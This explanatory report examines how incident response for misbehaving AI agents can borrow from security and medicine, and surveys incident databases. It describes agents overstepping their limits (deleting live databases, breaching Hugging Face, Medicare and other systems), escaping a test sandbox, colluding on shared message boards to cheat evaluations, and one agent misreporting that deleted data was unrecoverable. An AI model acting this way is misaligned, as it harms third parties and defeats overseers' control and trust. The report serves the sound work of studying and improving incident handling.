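# What incident response for misbehaving AI agents can borrow from computer security and patient safety

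## What counts as an AI agent incident, and what does responding to one involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Incident response means noticing that an organisation's computer system has failed or come under attack, limiting the damage, finding the cause and repairing it. Security teams have done this for decades and have written procedures for most of the incidents they meet. Nobody has yet settled on equivalent procedures for agents, which can delete files, spend money or write to strangers even when nobody has asked them to or broken into the system.

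### The parts of an agent

An agent's output goes straight to a tool, whereas a chatbot's answer does nothing until a person acts on it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide an agent into components, and the division matters because different organisations control different components. The central component is a model, today usually a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Every request includes a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions. Ordinary software known as scaffolding assembles the text the model receives, turns the model's output into commands for the tools, and feeds the results back in. The model then produces the next command, and the loop continues until the task ends or something stops it.

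An AI system can be more or less of an agent, depending on how independently it works. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent products, required a system to work with little supervision, pursue a broadly stated goal by breaking it into steps, change things in its surroundings, and cope with vague instructions. Its practical tests were whether the system could make at least three tool calls without human help and whether it had write access to a computer. Write access matters here because a system that can only read has far fewer ways to do harm.

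### A deleted database, and who can do what about it

Take an invented case. A web-hosting firm runs an agent on its file server, and an employee tells the agent to tidy a project folder. One file in the folder has a name that makes it look like an old export. It is in fact the live database behind a dental clinic's booking page. The agent deletes it along with some genuine clutter and reports that the folder is tidy. (The case is not far-fetched: a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, according to Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*.)

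The company that trained the model is the *developer*. The hosting firm is the *deployer*, because it put into use an agent built on that model. The employee is the *user*. The clinic, which neither built nor used the agent, is an *affected third party*.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and test results; requests that reach its own servers, for as long as it keeps them | The model, its safeguards, and who has access to it |
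| Deployer (hosting firm) | The agent's settings, permissions and command logs; the file server and its backups | Permissions, standing instructions, and whether the agent runs at all |
| User (employee) | The request and the agent's replies | The wording of the request; whether the task continues |
| Affected third party (clinic) | A booking page that no longer works | Almost nothing, beyond complaining |

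The clinic may not know that an AI system was involved, since most of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index do not by default tell third parties that they are AI. The developer cannot see what happens at the clinic. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem, in which the signs of an incident are spread across companies and no single company sees them all.

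Real arrangements are often more complicated than those in the table. Another company may build the model into a product and sell that product to the deployer, and that company then holds some of the logs. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which people reach through a website, a programming interface, or other firms' products such as the coding tool Cursor.

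### The steps of a response

The standard American guide comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), groups the work into detecting, responding and recovering, with preparation going on all the time. When NIST published the previous edition in 2012, organisations usually finished with an incident in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. For the deleted database, it helps to divide the work further, into seven steps.

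*Detection* comes first, and in this case no alarm goes off. The agent has reported success, and the server has recorded a command that the account was permitted to issue. The hosting firm finds out when the clinic's receptionist telephones. This is not unusual. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Software can detect some incidents. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that checks the agent's surroundings against a set of rules after each action. If a rule matches, the agent carries out the containment and repair that the rule specifies, and the system then derives a new rule to catch similar plans before the agent acts on them. The method depends on having a rule that fits the harm, and it is hard to write one for a file that looked old but was not.

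*Triage* means deciding which reports to handle first, and who should handle them. The firm knows that a clinic cannot see its appointments, which is more urgent than the loss of some old invoices, even though it does not yet know whether the cause is a failed disk, a colleague's mistake, an intruder or the agent. On its security blog, Microsoft treats context as central to severity, because wrong medical information is more serious than a wrong trivia answer even if the technical failure is identical. Microsoft also warns that security teams sort incidents by whether they damaged the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data, and that reports matching none of these tend to end up under "other". A deleted database fits "availability" well enough, but an abusive email that an agent sends in the firm's name has no obvious category.

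*Containment* means stopping the incident from continuing or spreading. The agent may still be working through other folders. A checklist in *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, calls for responders to revoke the agent's credentials, block its outgoing connections, freeze its queued tasks and take a snapshot of the environment it was running in. The snapshot is easy to skip, but closing the agent's session may erase the conversation history and stored memory that would explain the deletion. Microsoft advises containing the harm before establishing its cause, and its *Incident response readiness for AI systems* sets a target of being able to take at least one containing action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident.

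The next step is *notification*. The firm tells the clinic what happened and may also have to report to a regulator, depending on where it operates and how bad the harm is. It should also tell the developer, for whom a vague message is nearly useless. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the channel the customer used to reach it, and the location. Most of the reporting forms in their survey ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

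*Investigation* establishes what happened and why. The deployer can find out a good deal on its own. Microsoft (2026) describes tools that show which agents an organisation has running, how it has configured them, what data they may reach, and whether they used that access as expected. In the clinic's case, this would show the delete command and the account that issued it, but not why the agent took the file for clutter. To find that out, investigators would want the exact instructions, the list of files as the agent received it, and the model's chain of thought, which is the working text that many models produce before they act. These are available only if somebody kept them. Ordinary privacy practice works against that because it favours minimal logging and short retention, and Microsoft advises settling the conflict before an incident.

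*Remediation* removes the cause of an incident or makes a recurrence less likely. Restoring the clinic's database from a backup is recovery, because it brings the appointments back but leaves the cause in place. To prevent a recurrence, the hosting firm could take away the agent's power to delete, or require a person to approve each deletion. Either fix is quick but protects only the hosting firm. The developer could train the model to check whether a file is in use before removing it, which would also protect other companies that give similar agents access to their files.

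*Learning* is the easiest step to skip once the booking page works again. Under the *SoK* checklist, responders turn the incident into a regression test, which engineers rerun after every later change to the system. NIST wants organisations to apply the lessons to all their other security work, including preparation. The lesson from the clinic's case would reach other hosting firms only if someone published it.

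### Incidents, near misses, vulnerabilities and adverse events

If the employee had instead seen the delete command on the screen and killed the process in time, people would disagree about whether that was an "AI incident".

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms, would count an attempted deletion that an employee stopped by killing the agent's process. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. For an event to count as near harm, something outside the system must have prevented the damage, as the employee did here. If the agent's own built-in check had blocked the deletion, the event would usually not qualify, because the safeguard would have worked as designed.

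The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, would not count it as an incident, because the definition in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) requires actual harm. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss to a company counts as harm to property, so the original deletion is an incident under this definition too. Near misses are classed separately as "AI hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* applies the same two definitions to the news reports the monitor collects.

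The disagreement is partly about labels, since the OECD's monitor gathers hazards as well as incidents, but it matters more once somebody counts incidents or attaches a legal duty to the word. Sidhu and colleagues find that most policy-oriented definitions agree with the OECD's, while *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses and reports that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. For incident response, it is clearest to use *incident* for an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused or contributed to harm, and *near miss* for an event that could have caused harm but did not. Both deserve much the same investigation, but only an incident leaves someone to notify and something to restore.

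A *vulnerability* is a condition, specifically a weakness that someone could exploit to break a system's security, and it can exist for years before anything happens. If a stranger could make the agent delete the database by planting a sentence in a document, the agent has a vulnerability. The term fits less well when the agent simply tends to mistake live files for clutter, because that tendency can cause harm without anyone exploiting it. Safety engineers would call it a "hazard". Longpre and colleagues give the two terms the same core definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and distinguish them mainly by which profession uses them. Their umbrella term is "flaw". In the OECD's terminology, a hazard can be an event as well as a condition.

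The term *adverse event* comes from medicine, where it means harm that follows the use of a product or treatment, whether or not the product or treatment caused it. In computer security, Nelson and colleagues use it for any event with a negative consequence, including power failures and natural disasters. Both usages leave the cause open, so the term is useful when the receptionist calls and all anyone knows is that a database vanished on an afternoon when an agent was at work. To decide whether an adverse event is an AI incident, Atherton and McGregor's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

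### Why agent failures fit the older categories badly

The NIST guide uses a federal statute's definition of an incident as something that endangers data or systems "without lawful authority", or that violates the law or a security or acceptable-use policy. Nelson and colleagues give seven examples, all of which begin with an attacker. The hosting firm's agent, however, had valid credentials and an instruction from an employee. The deletion could still count as a policy violation if the firm had a policy that covered it, but a team that follows the examples will look for an intruder.

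AI agents have repeatedly caused harm without an attacker being involved. Kumar and colleagues assembled 487 public records of agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. Of these, 92 are safety failures that no adversary triggered, and 87 of those caused actual harm. By comparison, only 2 of the 199 records in which researchers or vendors disclosed a weakness involved actual harm. These figures cover only what became public, and Kumar and colleagues warn against using them to estimate a failure rate. They do show a mismatch with testing, because InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 security tests for agents, contains only cases that an attacker triggers.

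Responders also can't rely on replaying the failure. With conventional software, an engineer feeds in the input that caused the failure, watches it fail again, applies the patch and checks that the same input now works. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same request can end differently from one run to the next. LeadDev's *Your incident response wasn’t built for AI* (2026) points to batching, in which the hardware processes many requests together, as another source of variation.

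If a failure occurs with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Suppose the agent deletes the live database once in 200 runs on average. An engineer who repeats the request 100 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing the failure, and would need roughly 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A handful of clean runs after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked, which is why Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of a fix instead of a single passing test.

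Many companies also build on the same models. Nearly all of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Conventional software has long shared components too, but a firm that finds a fault in a shared code library can often patch its own copy. The hosting firm cannot patch a model that runs on the developer's servers. It and every other deployer can only work around the fault, after each discovers it separately. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive flaw reports do not pass them on by default, so whoever discovers a flaw that affects several developers has to report it to each.

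Finally, there may be no line of code to correct. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists patchable vulnerabilities among the things that traditional incident response assumes and AI systems lack. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, later adjustments to the model, its instructions and the documents it has read. An investigation, even by the developer, may narrow down the causes without isolating one defect. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company's best explanation, according to Ezell and colleagues, was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

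This last difference is easy to overstate. Scaffolding is ordinary code with ordinary bugs, and Ezell and colleagues describe how an agent can fail to fix a program because the scaffolding does not show it all of the error messages. Permissions are exact settings that a deployer can change in a minute. In the clinic's case, the agent's permission to delete contributed at least as much as the model's misjudgement, and the firm can correct that by changing the setting.

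Work on AI incidents has so far made more progress on describing them than on handling them. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for a report and explicitly excludes what to do after an incident. Three older systems have long been used for responding to incidents. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, people report a security weakness privately to those who can fix it and publish it after an agreed time. Computer emergency response teams receive reports of security incidents, coordinate the response between organisations and warn others who may be exposed. Medicine collects reports of harm from products already in use, before anyone has proved the cause, and investigates what went wrong.

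## How were the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 handled?

By late 2026, enough cases were public to show how companies respond when an agent does damage that nobody asked for. Five dates matter in each case: when the agent acted, when someone inside the company got the first warning, when the company understood what had happened, when it told the people affected, and when the public found out. Companies seldom publish all five. OpenAI has come closest, in one case that the victim had already made public.

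Two of the cases involve products that customers were using. The others come from training, testing or internal use. When the developer runs the agent itself, it is also the deployer, so one company holds the model, the permissions and the logs, which should make it easier to respond. But no customer is watching the agent work, and the organisation affected usually doesn't know that a test is under way.

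### Deployed products

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin wrote on X at the time that he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. The agent then told him that nobody could undo the deletion, but he recovered the data with Replit's rollback feature. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate development databases from live ones.

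The deletion, its discovery and the public apology all happened within a few days, but little of that speed was due to any procedure. Lemkin owned the data, was at the keyboard and had a large following. The receptionist at the dental clinic would have had none of those advantages. The agent's false message about the rollback also matters to responders, because anyone who relied on it would have given up on data that could still be recovered.

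A year later, in July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did similar damage to several customers. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, is a machine-written summary of news reports, so it is weak evidence. According to the entry, multiple developers lost files and whole databases, and OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. It gives no date for when OpenAI learned of the losses or contacted those affected. If the summary is right about the warning, OpenAI foresaw the problem. But a general warning is no substitute for an incident notice, from which a developer whose database has just vanished could learn that the model is the likely cause and that other customers have lost theirs in the same way.

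### OpenAI and Hugging Face (internal testing)

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Most of what the public knows about the response comes from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the incident, but they covered only 7 to 13 July, so the account of the warnings before then comes from OpenAI alone.

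Those warnings began about six weeks before the break-in. In the test environment, OpenAI used JFrog's server program Artifactory to supply agents with software packages without connecting them to the internet. Agents started leaving each other notes on that server in May, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to get online. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The activity continued through June.

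On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities, and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

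OpenAI does not defend that advice in its report. The advice is hard to defend, since the responders had identified the two behaviours that would matter most in July, but it is easier to understand. A port sweep looks a lot like the activity expected in a hacking test, so an on-call engineer who stops an expensive evaluation because the agents are attacking things will often have stopped one that was going to plan.

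The next warning was harder to ignore, because the agents' traffic took Artifactory down late on 4 July. Responders trying to restore it on 5 July found that it had been compromised at administrator level, with an unauthorised user account, unauthorised storage areas and plug-ins that could run commands. They opened a security incident, took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was online less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and allowed the cyber evaluations to resume on 7 July.

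OpenAI handled the software vulnerability in a quick and orderly way. It found a bug in someone else's product and told the maker the next day. But there was no such process for dealing with the other half of the problem, that agents were pooling stolen access and working around the limits of the test. According to the report, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not at that point know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered, although responders in the same company had described the board eight days earlier.

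Agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight UTC on 8 July. They got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and kept going until 13 July, running code on 41 of its server workers and downloading four private code repositories. None of this set off an alert at OpenAI that led anyone to Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, blames inadequate monitoring, which is fair for these days but does not cover the weeks before, when the monitoring had worked and people had decided the result could wait. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarizes the failure better, saying that OpenAI both missed signs and failed to act on them.

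Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

A full response finally began after an alert at 12:03 on 19 July that agents in the same family of tests were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. These figures make Microsoft's target of one containing action within an hour of declaring an incident seem more reasonable, although that hour starts at the declaration and not at the first alert.

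On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. During its own response, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Comparing the two sets of evidence made the link clear that same day, and OpenAI published it on 21 July. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, write that OpenAI waited until five days after Hugging Face's announcement to confirm its part. By OpenAI's chronology, it was unaware of the link for the first four of those days and published its statement the day after discovering it.

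Stopping the run on 27 June probably would not have prevented the break-in by itself. OpenAI did halt the cyber evaluations in early July, but the agents found another way out within about a day of the restart. Some of them were running on a model that OpenAI had trained while the message board and the accidental internet access were available. Escalating the findings of 27 June to the people who could delay the restart would have done more than the halt. Those people would have had eleven days before the agents got out again on 8 July, and they would have rebuilt the server knowing what the agents had been using it for.

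OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It explains that an agent's behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take several specialist teams. OpenAI says it is now writing rules for which behaviours require escalation, how severe each is, which teams must take part, and who has the authority to pause a run, tell affected parties or approve a restart. The rules on authority bear most directly on 27 June, because an on-call engineer shouldn't have to decide alone whether attempts to get round a boundary are part of the exercise.

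### The German wiki (internal evaluation)

OpenAI's agents also used an outside website, DseWiki, as a message board. DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language site about programming that anyone can edit. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a report by independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective. According to the report, agents working on OpenAI's evaluation tasks spent about two months on the site swapping tips on how to cheat. The researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, and about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

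The wiki's moderators noticed first and began deleting the pages in June. One agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page. The activity later stopped abruptly, after visits to the site from addresses connected with OpenAI. The Nightingale researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had found the wiki and shut the agents off. The evidence for this is circumstantial, but it fits what came out afterwards.

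The public learned of the incident in early September, from Reuters. Unnamed employees told the news agency that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI then confirmed the incident but did not say when it had found out. It denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not address the complaint about executives. Earlier, after the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress had written to ask whether OpenAI knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer. The European Commission received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

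OpenAI said it had followed a normal security playbook for the Hugging Face incident, but had treated the wiki incident as an example of misalignment like others it had already shared, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. It added that neither the company nor the field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised to publish one. The Next Web accepts part of this defence, noting that Hugging Face had suffered a security breach, whereas the wiki incident looked to OpenAI more like a research finding.

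There was no standard to follow, but that is a weaker excuse for OpenAI not telling the wiki's moderators, who were spending their time removing thousands of pages. A research finding does not normally leave outsiders with cleaning up to do. The incident also resembled the Hugging Face breach, since in both cases the agents built a shared board and used it to get around an evaluation. OpenAI announced its role in that breach a day after discovering it, but did not disclose the wiki incident for weeks.

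### The Medicare statistics portal (internal training and evaluation)

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. The model was not intended for release and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It had trouble finding the figures. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time, it got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were exposed.

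Nobody at either organisation noticed the breach for almost two months. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to search its old training and evaluation records for other victims. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which reconstructs the episode from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the search covered billions of runs and that OpenAI's security team had written up the breach by 12 August.

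OpenAI then took 29 days to notify Australia. It sent an email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security problems. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch, describes the email as five paragraphs signed "Best". Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in person earlier that month. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

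From there the delay was partly Australia's:

- **11 September, 2.12 p.m.:** Services Australia's security staff open the email during their daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **14 September:** after the weekend, they begin checking whether the vulnerability is genuine.
- **15 September:** they confirm it, and the agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency.
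- **19 September:** the news reaches the Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute, nine days after the email.
- **22 September:** Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time, although the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence.
- **23 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach and calls it "obviously unacceptable", as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, reports.

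The wording of the email helps explain the slow start. OpenAI had written about a "security vulnerability", so the staff who read it tested whether the claim was true, as people usually do with a vulnerability report from a stranger. But the email also said that a model had already used the weakness to read files and write one. That made it a report of an intrusion too, which calls for a different first step.

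OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, went to Australia to answer lawmakers' questions on 6 October. There the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). It said it had waited 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a complete account. It now accepts that it should have passed on preliminary findings.

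Waiting did not make OpenAI's account accurate, though wanting to be accurate is a respectable reason to wait. In the September email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In a later statement, which Gibson (2026) reproduces at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Services Australia was able to confirm the vulnerability on 15 September, so it had stayed open for at least 34 days after OpenAI had a written record of it. A two-line message in August would have let the agency close it.

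The review had also found activity at three other Australian public bodies. At one, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents had tried and failed to get past access controls, and the data they downloaded appears to have been public. OpenAI judged that this fell below its threshold for telling anyone, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That may be true of the downloads, but the failed attempts were a near miss. The institute could have used the information, since the same model turned to the Medicare portal next.

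The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also acknowledged that the government did not give the wider implications early attention, because it had designed and tested its procedures for malicious attacks and officials were unsure whether this was something new. OpenAI had described much the same confusion on its own side after the Hugging Face incident.

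### Google and Anthropic (testing and internal use)

Far less is public about Google's case. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was running a test, and Google took nearly two months to tell the public. It did so only because the *Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank. They do not say who discovered the intrusions or when the three companies learned of them. Because the lab was running an agent that Google had built, each could reasonably have expected the other to notify the companies.

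Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations. Smalley and Greig note that it has not named the organisations. Outsiders therefore can't check how quickly Anthropic notified them.

In another Anthropic case, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, together with other actions by its models on real websites, and called the overall impact minimal. The tip had ended up as spam, so it probably misled no one. The police still called the two months that Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Their irritation is understandable, because a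 false lead in a murder inquiry does its harm early. If a detective had believed the tip, a correction two months later would have been useless.

### Where the time went

The delay is easiest to divide in the Medicare case. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, about 54 passed because nobody noticed the breach and 29 because OpenAI chose to finish its investigation first. (Albanese's count of 84 days mixes American and Australian dates.) OpenAI says its current systems would have caught the activity and paged staff for urgent review. Even if that is right, better monitoring would shorten only the first period. OpenAI could have shortened the second with the monitoring it already had, by sending the email before it finished investigating.

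The Hugging Face incident was mainly a failure to escalate. An internal team had seen the behaviour by late May and responders had described it by late June, but the people who could have acted on it did not have all the information. Between 8 and 19 July there was also a failure to notice what was happening. Once OpenAI knew, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. This was the fastest disclosure of the internal cases, but also the only one in which the victim had already announced the breach and was looking for the culprit. We can't know how quickly OpenAI would have published otherwise, though the wiki case suggests it might have taken longer.

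Evidence from OpenAI's own employees indicates that the company chose not to disclose the wiki incident. Google also chose to delay disclosure, if Fischer and Presta have the sequence of events right. The Philadelphia delay can't be split into detection and reporting, because the police's two months cover both. Outsiders forced both OpenAI and Google to disclose.

Failing to escalate an incident can be hard to distinguish from choosing not to disclose it. OpenAI classified the wiki incident as misalignment, which may have been an honest judgement by researchers who see strange behaviour every week. But this meant that nobody followed the security team's usual practices, which include contacting the victim. The moderators could therefore go uninformed without anyone deciding to withhold the information.

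This section covers only cases that became public, often because something had gone wrong with the response. An incident in which the developer stopped the agent within minutes and called the affected site would be unlikely to make the news. The delays below are therefore examples of what can happen and may not be typical.

| Incident | Who found it | From event to the company understanding it | From understanding to telling those affected | From event to public notice | Main source of delay |
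|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database, July 2025 (deployed) | The user | Days at most | The user already knew | Days | Little delay |
| GPT-5.6 Sol deletions, July 2026 (deployed) | Users | Not known | Users found the losses themselves | Not known | Not known |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 (internal testing) | Hugging Face | 9 days; 55 days after the first warning | Same day | 5 days (Hugging Face); 10 days (OpenAI) | Failing to escalate, then failing to notice |
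| German wiki, active in June 2026 (internal evaluation) | Moderators, then outside researchers | Not known | Not known | At least two months after moderators began deleting pages; staff had known for weeks | Choosing not to tell |
| Medicare portal, 19 June 2026 (internal training and evaluation) | OpenAI, in a later review | About 54 days | 29 days | 96 days | Failing to notice, then choosing to wait |
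| Gemini and three companies, 2026 (outside lab's test) | Not known | Not known | Not known | Nearly two months | Choosing not to tell |
| Philadelphia police tip, July 2026 (testing or internal use) | Anthropic | Within the two months before it told police | Within the same two months | More than two months | Failing to notice or to tell; the split is not known |

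## What do AI incident databases show, and what do they miss?

A hosting firm whose agent has just deleted a live database will want to know whether the same model has done this to anyone else. It might find out from five public databases: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the MIT AI Incident Tracker and the Agent Incident Registry. All five depend on somebody having disclosed the failure. They differ considerably in which people or software read each disclosure and in how much detail they keep.

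### How the databases find, check and label entries

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Members of the public submit reports, and editors look for more. Each report is a single article or statement, and editors group all the reports of one event into a numbered incident. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), but it has far fewer incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed just over 750 incidents, and incident numbers had passed 1,670 by early September 2026.

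The database hosts several labelling schemes, some for the type of harm and others for the technical cause, to allow for reasonable disagreement about how to classify an event. Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole collection.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker relabels the AI Incident Database's records and collects none of its own. It classifies each incident by what caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, when it arose, how severe it was, and which of seven areas of risk it belongs to. A post on the AI Incident Database's blog explains that people want language models to do this kind of relabelling because the models can keep up with a growing number of reports and apply a new scheme to old records. But the models can't label an incident that the database's editors never entered.

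The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository is a hand-curated collection that accepts public submissions and covers controversies as well as incidents. Its definition of an incident includes potential harm but explicitly requires that the event "becomes public", a limit that also applies to the other four.

The OECD's monitor is much the largest. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026, and software produces nearly all of it. OECD describes the steps:

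1. A news service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same happening into "events", and passes on the events that concern AI.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models then label each article separately, and the most common label among the articles becomes the label of the event.
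4. Another model writes a title, a summary and labels such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD does not verify the articles. Its monitor's page showed about 18,712 entries at the end of October, and the monitor added roughly 27 a day over the next five weeks, which a team of volunteers would struggle to read.

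Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the only one of the five databases built for agents, describes itself as "CVE for agent incidents", after the system that gives each publicly known software vulnerability a permanent number. Curators add a record only after retrieving a supporting source and copying a sentence from it that establishes what happened. As far as the source allows, they also record who acted, how the event began, and whether a safeguard worked.

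### What the Agent Incident Registry study found

To build the registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, court filings and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a supporting source. One curator settled the labels and a second person reviewed every record. The reviewer could see the existing labels, so the study does not measure how often two people would independently agree.

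The study separates harm that happened from harm that someone has only shown to be possible. In June 2025 researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. No customer is known to have lost data this way, so the registry counts this as a demonstration. It counts Replit's deletion of Jason Lemkin's database as realised harm.

An agent itself acted in 380 of the 487 records. In most of the others, someone attacked the AI system or a person acted on its output. Excluding self-driving vehicles and other systems that do not use generative AI leaves 336 of the 380, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm.

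It would be easy to read this as a one-in-four chance that an agent does damage, or that an agent failure does. It is neither, as the sources of the 336 records show:

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse observed in the wild | 56 | 44 |
| Failure that no adversary triggered | 38 | 34 |
| Weakness disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 164 | 2 |
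| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |
| All | 336 | 81 |

Disclosed weaknesses and demonstrations make up 242 of the records, and only 3 of those involved harm, as one would hope from security research. Of the other 94 records, 83% involved harm. The overall figure of 24% therefore depends on how much each kind of source published. If researchers published another hundred harmless demonstrations, it would fall to about 19% without any agent becoming safer. Kumar and colleagues make the same point by removing sources. The share rises to 31% without the records from one prolific security blog, and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

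Calculating a rate of risk requires dividing the number of incidents by the total number of tasks that agents carried out, including the millions in which nothing went wrong. Neither the registry nor any of the other four databases has that total.

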